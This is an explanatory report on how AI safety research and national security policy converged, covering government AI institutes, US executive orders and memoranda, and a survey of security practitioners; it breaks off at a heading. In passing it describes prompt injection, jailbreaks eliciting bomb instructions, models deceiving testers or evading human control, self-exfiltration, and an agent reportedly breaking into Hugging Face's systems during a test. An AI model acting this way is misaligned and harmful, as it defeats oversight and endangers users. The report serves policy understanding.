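# AI safety research and national security policy

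## What are AI safety research and national security policy, and how did they meet?

AI safety research is work to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against human intentions. National security policy is how a government protects a state from attack and keeps it strong against its rivals. Officials in defence ministries, intelligence agencies, cyber-defence centres and foreign ministries make this policy. The two fields developed separately. They first had substantial contact in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the most capable AI models. In October 2024 President Joe Biden gave the American institute a formal role in national security. Researchers and officials have since cooperated but also quarrelled, often over what the word "safety" covers.

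### The researchers

AI safety researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and, since 2023, government institutes. Two documents from Singapore illustrate this range. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff of the Shanghai AI Lab, the National University of Singapore, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, and the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes.

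*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces AI safety research to the mid-2000s, when discussion centred on how to keep a hypothetical AI of human-level or greater general ability beneficial to humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and co-authors, 2016) focused instead on accidents in the machine learning of the day. The range of risks has since widened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks such as upheaval in the labour market.

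Alignment, one of the four lines of work that matter most for this report, means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. If the raters like flattery, the model can learn to flatter, which is a minor form of misalignment. Many researchers entered the field because of a much more serious form, loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it.

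A second group tests models for dangerous abilities. In an "uplift study", for instance, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helps. Researchers care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and would like to test them before release (pre-deployment testing).

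Interpretability researchers try to understand what goes on inside a model. Some of their tools score how much each feature of an input contributed to the output. Such a tool might show that a model that reads chest scans relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image and not on the lung.

The last line of work is preventing misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. A company may train its model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes and add a filter to catch what the model fails to refuse. It then pays a "red team" to find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past both.

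### The officials

National security officials come to AI with older goals, the first of which is military advantage. The current American statement of this goal is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, President Donald Trump set out to maintain "technical overmatch" (clear superiority) over adversaries and told agencies to get the most advanced commercial models to their staff without delay.

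Officials also want to defend the country against people who use AI to break into a power grid or build a weapon, and to protect AI systems themselves from attack. The White House definition of "AI security" covers only the protection of AI systems. It means preserving their confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that outsiders cannot read them, alter them or knock them offline.

Officials also try to deny technology to rivals, using tools such as counter-intelligence and export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad. Biden (2024) judged in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security goals, through methods that have included espionage, insiders, investment schemes and research collaborations.

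Finally, most of them want to avoid a war that nobody chose. A warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, or an autonomous weapon that fires without an order, could start one. This goal conflicts with the first, because the quickest way to field a new weapon is to test it less.

Some of the officials' vocabulary is close to the researchers'. Trump's memorandum requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". An alignment researcher could accept that as a description of the technical problem, but officials and researchers differ on whose objectives count. For an official, they are those of the chain of command. Bengio and colleagues leave this open in their definition of misalignment, where the relevant intentions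 and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

### Safety and security

In ordinary English, safety concerns harm in general and security concerns harm by an adversary. For example, checking an aircraft's wings is part of aviation safety, while checking passengers' bags is part of airport security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both, including in discussions of AI.

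Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number she computes from the text. Bob computes the number again, and if the two differ, he knows something went wrong. This safety measure works well against noise but not against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have. Lin and colleagues would likewise sort AI risks by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

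Rare failures also matter more when an adversary is trying to cause them. If a model fails dangerously on one in a million ordinary requests and receives ten million a day, a safety engineer expects about ten failures a day and can work on reducing that number. But an attacker who discovers what triggers the failure can produce it on every attempt. For this reason, safety specialists tend to estimate probabilities while security specialists plan for the worst case, as Qi, Huang and colleagues explain in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). A test result that reassures safety specialists may therefore mean very little to security specialists.

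Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm, whereas Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two tests usually give the same answer. They differ when someone with bad intentions asks an unaltered model for help with a pathogen, a case that did much to bring researchers and officials together. This is a security problem if judged by intent, but a safety problem if judged by the direction of harm, because nobody has attacked the model.

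Official usage has not settled the point. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AI safety covers harms "deliberate or accidental", which includes the pathogen case, while AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers. Bengio and colleagues divide the terms in much the same way. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, gives encoding human values as an example of safety and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. Read literally, neither covers the would-be poisoner. Governments increasingly use "AI security" more broadly, to cover both attacks *on* AI systems and attacks on other people *with* them. The UK institute adopted this broader sense when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

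Many real failures are failures of both safety and security, whichever definition one picks. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, the break-in is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. Prompt injection is a less obvious case, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads it obeys the attacker instead of its user. This is a security failure because someone attacked the system. It is also a safety failure because the attack worked through a flaw in how the assistant was built and trained: it could not tell whose instructions to follow, and that would be a flaw even without an attacker.

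Jailbreaks divide opinion for the same reason. When researchers showed that they could get a model to explain how to build a bomb, critics replied that the explanation was naive and impractical, so no one was in danger. Qi and colleagues grant that the immediate hazard was moderate, but still count the episode as a serious security failure because outsiders could bypass the developer's guardrail at will. They argue that better models will give better answers, and that the time to learn how to build a guardrail that holds is before those answers become dangerous. I don't think the critics' point answers this argument, because it concerns only the models available then.

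The distinction between safety and security matters in practice because institutions are built around it. Qi and colleagues note that in nuclear energy, negotiators handled the two separately, and each developed different rules for sharing information. This makes sense because an accident report is most useful when every operator reads it, while a description of a working attack is most useful when very few people have it. If an AI test finds a failure that is both a safety and a security problem, the test's owner has reasons to publish the result and reasons to withhold it.

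### Defence grants and chip controls

Funding connected the two fields before policy did. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, was promoting a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. It paid for defences against adversarial attacks, such as tiny changes to an image that cause a model to misread it. The military probably wanted to stop enemies from blinding its surveillance systems with painted patterns. The programme gave academics funding for a hard problem that many of them already wanted to solve.

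The National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, offered grants in 2023 for "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems" but expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. Qi and colleagues cite the two programmes as evidence that the US government treated safety and security as separate subjects. Some researchers had already stopped separating them. In a 2021 research agenda, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors counted many security problems as part of AI safety.

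The next step came in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials wanted to hold back China's military and surveillance capabilities. They did not cite preventing AI accidents as a reason, although some safety advocates have since defended the controls on safety grounds. The controls also mattered to safety researchers because they treated computing power as something a government could measure and restrict. A year later, American officials used computing power to decide which AI developers had to report to them.

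### Britain puts both groups in one building

Britain announced a government taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. When Ian Hogarth arrived as its chair in June, the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher. By September he had a team with over 50 years of combined experience and an advisory board that included both AI researchers and national security officials. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. It also included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser.

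AI researchers and security officials each had something the other lacked. Hogarth promised researchers the resources they would find at a leading AI company, including deep access to the companies' models. The case for involving security officials was that a model good at writing software could worsen cyberattacks and one good at biology could worsen biological threats. Hogarth argued that the government needed its own people to check for these risks, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". The taskforce's first partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could replicate and adapt on their own.

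On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a common statement. That statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), attributes the substantial risks of frontier AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This combined the main worry of security officials, misuse, with that of alignment researchers, loss of control. The sentence didn't commit anyone to act on either, which may help explain why so many governments could agree to it.

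On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies made a more practical agreement to work together on testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. Governments had been willing to name the dangers alongside China, a rival, but they planned to test for them with governments that had "aligned interests".

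### The first safety institutes

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which the prime minister had announced on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The government asked it to test four things: abilities that could help a malicious user, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving a human operator.

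Ministers justified the institute partly on grounds of secrecy, claiming that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". This reasoning is strongest for weapons. To judge whether a model's advice would really help somebody build one, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and what the right answers are, and states guard that knowledge closely. The claim is weaker for other risks. A university laboratory needs no security clearance to study whether a model deceives its users, though it does need access to the model.

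The institute depended on companies to give it access, was not a regulator, and would not certify any system as safe. But its funding, beginning with the £100 million already invested in the taskforce, helped it recruit. After a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and by its third progress report it had begun to test models before their release.

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute around the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. People argued about its scope from the start, and members of one official advisory panel disagreed over whether a broad definition of safety would help the institute or distract it. NIST later reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service lists two gaps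 in those agreements: they did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they left out the other frontier companies.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the main American measure of the period on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, covers civil rights, jobs, privacy and much else. Most relevant here, it defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

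Biden gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically in a wide range of targets. The third example is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is alignment researchers' central fear, and the legal definition listed it alongside two threats that would concern any defence ministry. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, which was based on what the model could do without them.

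Companies that were building such models, or intended to, had to give the federal government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was their training activities and how they protected them. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and how the companies guarded the weights against theft. The third was the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance, this meant tests concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

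The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, since nobody can measure danger directly before a model exists. Until the Commerce Department chose a better measure, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for models. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

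A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for the national defence. Because of that choice, reporting on self-replicating models and stolen weights had to serve a defence purpose, whatever the motives of the people who had asked for it. Safety researchers wanted somebody outside the companies to see the test results, while security officials wanted to know where the most powerful models were and how well their owners protected them. The order served both groups, but its reporting rules gave neither the power to stop a release.

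### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order also called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, a document of nearly 40 pages that he signed on 24 October 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. Its three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build a framework for international governance. Much of the text concerns the first objective, with instructions on chips, electricity, visas for foreign experts and protection from spies.

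For safety researchers, the important part was the US institute's new standing. Biden made it the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing, and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days. The tests were to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with the same dangerous abilities. The institute was to report its findings to the president through the national security adviser at least once a year. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, highlighted the institute's formal role among the main provisions.

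The classified work went to other agencies. The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects government networks, was to develop classified tests of how models could aid cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, was assigned nuclear and radiological risks. Both had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. Biden also told defence and intelligence agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, and suggested interpretability as one topic. This agenda went well beyond the robustness work that DARPA had funded five years earlier.

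The memorandum allowed the institute to examine the dangers a commercial model posed to the public, but the agency that wanted to use a model for the government's own military or intelligence work still decided whether it was fit for that use. Officials gained expert testers without giving them a say over weapons or surveillance, and in return researchers had access and influence as long as they worked on the questions officials assigned them.

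Little of this had time to happen before Biden left office. The 120-day deadline for the National Security Agency's tests fell in February 2025, and the institute's 180-day deadline fell in April. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Executive Order 14110 the same day, which removed the basis for the compulsory reports. He left Biden's memorandum, under which testing had always been voluntary, in force until June 2026, when he replaced it with his own.

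## What do security professionals fear from AI, and do safety researchers agree?

American security professionals' greatest fear is that an adversary will use AI as a weapon, and many AI safety researchers rank the same danger at or near the top of their concerns. Both groups also take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. They differ most over rivalry between states. Security professionals worry that a rival will get ahead in AI, while safety researchers worry about the risks that developers and governments will take to stay ahead.

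Academics have surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the future of their field, but until recently nobody had published a similar survey of national security staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began work on one in October 2025 and released the results in September 2026.

### What 111 practitioners answered

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had worked in the Defense Department, and about a third in the State Department. The sample included retired generals and former under secretaries.

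Each respondent ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to American national security. Adversarial misuse, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, appeared on 72% of the lists, and automated disinformation on 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of human agency to AI tied for third at 39%. A safety researcher would recognise this handover as a slow form of loss of control.

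Of the 42 specialists who answered extra questions about their own field of cybersecurity, 81% expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defence, but 57% still thought it would tilt the balance towards attackers. Just over half rated the use of AI to find software flaws and turn them into weapons as a critical risk. Several added that the likely victims were water systems, rural power suppliers and town governments, which have few staff and old weaknesses, rather than big companies.

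Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons. About half thought AI helped attackers more, and 12% thought it helped defenders more. A third said AI already added meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that this level of agreement surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. She hears more doubt from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Some survey respondents said that designing a pathogen is easier than growing, storing and spreading it. This may explain the doubt, since laboratory scientists know those difficulties at first hand.

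Only 2% of respondents saw no significant opportunity in military AI. Their leading military worry was that AI would drive operations faster than commanders could follow, which 62% put in their top three. They supported limits most strongly for nuclear weapons. 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use them, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities wanted to rule out weapons that kill without human authorisation (56%) and the use of AI in mass surveillance (52%).

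### Loss of control and catastrophe

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032. The median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, says that 33% of respondents expect loss of control within ten years. But 33% was the median estimate, meaning that half the respondents gave a probability of 33% or lower and half gave 33% or higher. The median alone doesn't show how many thought the event likely. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, so a quarter of respondents gave 75% or more, and the share who considered loss of control more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half. Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event, calling respondents "very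 confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which the report's figures don't support either.

The median also doesn't show that the estimates clustered towards both ends of the scale. Respondents were evenly divided over whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical.

Respondents gave much lower odds of a catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI causing more than ten million deaths before 2050. Most put the probability below 5%, though 26% put it at 10% or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many apparently imagine a loss of control that doesn't kill millions, and some written comments fit this reading. One respondent worried about not knowing what an organisation had handed over to AI, which backup procedures had disappeared and which human skills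 had declined.

Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept a risk below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared these limits with respondents' own risk estimates. In the survey's most quoted result, 61% put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable.

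This percentage covers only the 56 respondents who gave concrete answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or just under a third of the whole sample. About 25 of the 34, or 45% of the 56, placed the risk in a higher range than the limit they would accept, even though their profession involves accepting some risk for strategic gain. The other nine placed the risk and their limit in the same range, so some of them may think the risk is slightly below their limit.

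The press release is also imprecise about regulation. It reports that 93% of respondents favour "mandatory regulations" on AI cyber risks, but only the 42 people in the cybersecurity section answered that question, and the 93% combines three options. A hybrid of federal baselines and sector-specific rules drew 36%, and sector-specific standards drew 31%. Only 26%, about 11 people, chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The hybrid might well include binding rules, but the question did not specify. The same specialists agreed more clearly on timing, with 85% wanting oversight in place before AI systems reach the abilities in question.

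### How far to trust the survey

IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, took suggestions from participants and offered $150 for a completed survey, so the sample was not random. More than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Security professionals who think AI is overhyped had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, so the results probably overstate how worried the wider security workforce is. The ranking of threats may be more reliable than the level of alarm, although every respondent saw the options in the same order, which could have favoured those at the top. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey doesn't show what British or Chinese officials think.

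The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and was a partner from the start, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. IST says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that supporters don't determine the conclusions. The choice of questions may still reflect the partners' interests, though there is no sign that anyone tampered with the answers. The project took its inspiration from Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 weighed the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A survey based on that comparison will naturally include many questions about catastrophe.

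The survey's timing may have had the opposite effect, making estimates lower than they would have been in August. It closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had, during a test, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What safety researchers put first

Three sources together give a fair idea of what safety researchers believe, though no single survey shows the views of the whole field. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists, about half of them academics, to rate technical research topics they knew well. The specialists scored each topic from 1 to 5 on importance (how far a solution would reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage) and on tractability (how much progress another $10 million would buy in two years). O'Brien and colleagues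 multiplied the two averages to give each topic a score out of 25.

| Research topic | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
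| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |

Weapons and cyberattacks, which dominate the IST ranking, are two of the researchers' top five topics. But the order within the five means little, because only three or four people rated most of these topics (nine rated the monitoring of agents). Only about one in ten of the invited researchers took part. The list also left out policy work, so respondents could not say whether competition between states mattered more than any of these technical problems.

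A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), filled that gap. It questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. When the experts chose their three main concerns from a list of 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. They also rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. The panel was broader than the AI safety field. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff of the British and Korean safety institutes among the participants, but also risk managers from financial companies and policymakers from national governments. The two communities also overlap. Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, is listed as an author on the Delphi study.

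The Delphi experts' second most common concern, at 23.5%, was the concentration of power among those who own or control the strongest AI systems. This concern hardly appears in IST's findings, though some respondents disliked the government's dependence on a few large companies. O'Brien and colleagues' survey shows a similar difference. Its respondents wanted more money for monitoring AI agents but preferred systems outside direct government control because the same tools could be used for surveillance, whereas few security agencies would see their own control as the problem.

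The two sets of probabilities can't show whether the Delphi experts or IST's respondents are more worried, because the studies defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi experts look far more pessimistic. On average, they saw a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no further safeguards. But Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, while IST's threshold was ten million deaths.

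The third source, Bengio and colleagues' report of February 2026, doesn't rank risks but shows where a large group of scientists thought the evidence was strong. They found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI, but were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They also noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

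### Seven concerns side by side

In the table below, the column for security professionals draws on the IST survey.

| Concern | Security professionals | Safety researchers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Part of the top-ranked threat; 52% of cyber respondents call AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws a critical risk | Saeri and colleagues' panel chose weapons and cyberattacks most often as a main concern | Agree |
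| Biological misuse | Part of the top-ranked threat; 70% of specialists see a meaningful increase in risk now or within three years | Tests for weapons-related abilities rank second in O'Brien and colleagues | Agree |
| Theft of models | Some raise it in written answers; 39% put flaws in AI systems in their top three | Protecting model weights scores 4.5 out of 5 for importance | Agree |
| Loss of control | Median estimate of 33% within ten years; many fear a gradual surrender of decisions | Tests for deception and scheming rank third in O'Brien and colleagues | Differ in weight |
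| Bias and discrimination | None of the 58 findings concerns it | Among the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues; outside the scope of Bengio and colleagues in 2026 | Differ in weight |
| Military reliability | A central worry, above all in nuclear warning | Concerned about unreliable AI in general, less often about weapons | Differ in weight |
| An adversary's lead | Third-ranked concern about military AI | The race itself is among the most severe risks | Conflict |

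Security professionals and safety researchers both worry about the theft of AI models. Security officers think first of a foreign spy who copies a model's weights. Researchers worry about the spy too, but they also study "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers. Better access controls would hinder both kinds of theft, so either group could fund work that the other wants. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents expected slow progress. They rated access control 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, partly because the work needs years of engineering and more than $10 million.

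Security professionals take loss of control more seriously than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended in December 2025, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for it. IST's respondents may have given high estimates partly because they had in mind something milder than a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. They also focus more on what people do, such as trusting a system too much or forgetting how to work without it, while the researchers concentrate on models that mislead their testers. These problems need different remedies, since better staff training won't expose a deceptive model.

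Safety researchers also pay less attention to discrimination than they did. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in their 2025 report but left them out in 2026 to focus on risks from frontier AI capabilities. They presented this as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, and not as a judgement that bias matters less. In the IST report, "bias" usually means automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine recommends. Of the 42 people who answered its nuclear questions, 62% put automation bias among the top three risks, and the same share chose mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations. Safety researchers know automation bias well, but Bengio and colleagues have no separate chapter on military use, and armed forces have their own standards for when a system is reliable enough.

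Only the last row shows a real conflict. When IST asked about military AI, the danger that adversaries' systems would erode American technological superiority had the third-highest score. The natural response is to build faster. But Saeri and colleagues' experts rated "competitive dynamics", the danger that companies or states in a race will release unsafe systems, level with weapons as one of the most severe risks. To them, building faster makes the problem worse. The security professionals don't all want to race, either. More than half expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted Washington to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

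### Why private concern has not become policy

The survey sample may be part of the answer, because if it overstates concern in the wider security establishment, there is less concern to turn into policy. The published results also combine former officials, who can speak freely but no longer make decisions, with serving officials, who have to carry out their superiors' policy whatever they write in an anonymous survey.

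Security professionals' superiors have chosen to move quickly. The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump took the same position in a June memorandum. One respondent predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development.

The respondents widely supported action but did not agree on an alternative, and no particular domestic rule had majority support. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. When asked how much catastrophic risk was acceptable, 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Nearly all the cybersecurity specialists wanted some regulatory standard, but they split three ways over its form.

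Many respondents blamed a shortage of technical expertise in government. They described senior officials who could not tell marketing from fact and who relied on the companies they were supposed to oversee. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted the resulting risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. Respondents also complained that the government had no independent capacity to test AI systems, which would leave it relying on developers' own data when it disagreed with them. The country does have a testing institute, but the institute has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

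Respondents also knew of no agreed threshold or procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. This makes it harder to resolve what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Without a threshold set in advance, officials have to decide again for every new model whether to act or wait, and waiting is usually easier.

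Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is close to the rule that 96% of respondents supported. The rule was specific, and because it fitted existing American policy, no agency had to give up anything it was doing. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

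## What changed when governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names?

Britain took the word "safety" out of its AI institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. In Britain, work on alignment and loss of control grew afterwards, while planned work on bias disappeared. Alignment and loss of control have the least to do with spies and criminals, so work on them should have shrunk if the name change had set the research agenda. The American case is harder to interpret because the institute's tasks and leadership changed along with its name.

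### Britain's announcement

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI. Vice President JD Vance had spoken dismissively of safety at the summit, according to Axios, which first reported the new name.

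The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. He also narrowed the institute's remit, so that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

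Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, went further, saying its focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees his department, arguing that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations. His own department would remain responsible for bias, and ran a competition for technical remedies called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

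The letter's last substantive paragraph is the most important one for alignment researchers. Citing Yoshua Bengio's 2025 international report, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He had removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept loss of control in its remit, which the press release ten days earlier had not mentioned.

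Britain's reasons for the change are less certain. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn away from AI safety to match new American priorities. The timing fits, since the change came less than a month after Trump's inauguration and within days of the joint refusal in Paris. But Kyle never gave American pressure as a reason, and Washington had not yet renamed its own institute.

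### Was security always the focus?

Hogarth's claim is half right. Security officials had sat on the advisory board since the institute was a taskforce, and its founding document put "both AI safety and security" in scope. But that document also included plans to test AI's effects on society, covering privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

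Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, took the same view before a parliamentary committee. When the chair asked whether bias and discrimination were dimensions of safety, Clifford agreed and added electoral interference and misinformation, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Ministers had therefore presented the institute to MPs and the public as broader than a security body.

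The institute's published work was narrower than that promise well before February 2025. The AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, summarises about 25 posts from the year before the renaming, and none has bias or discrimination as its main subject. The first large set of test results, from May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. The institute may have examined bias within broader projects, but it was not presenting the subject as a priority. Hogarth's remark is a fair description of what the researchers had mostly been publishing.

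### The objections

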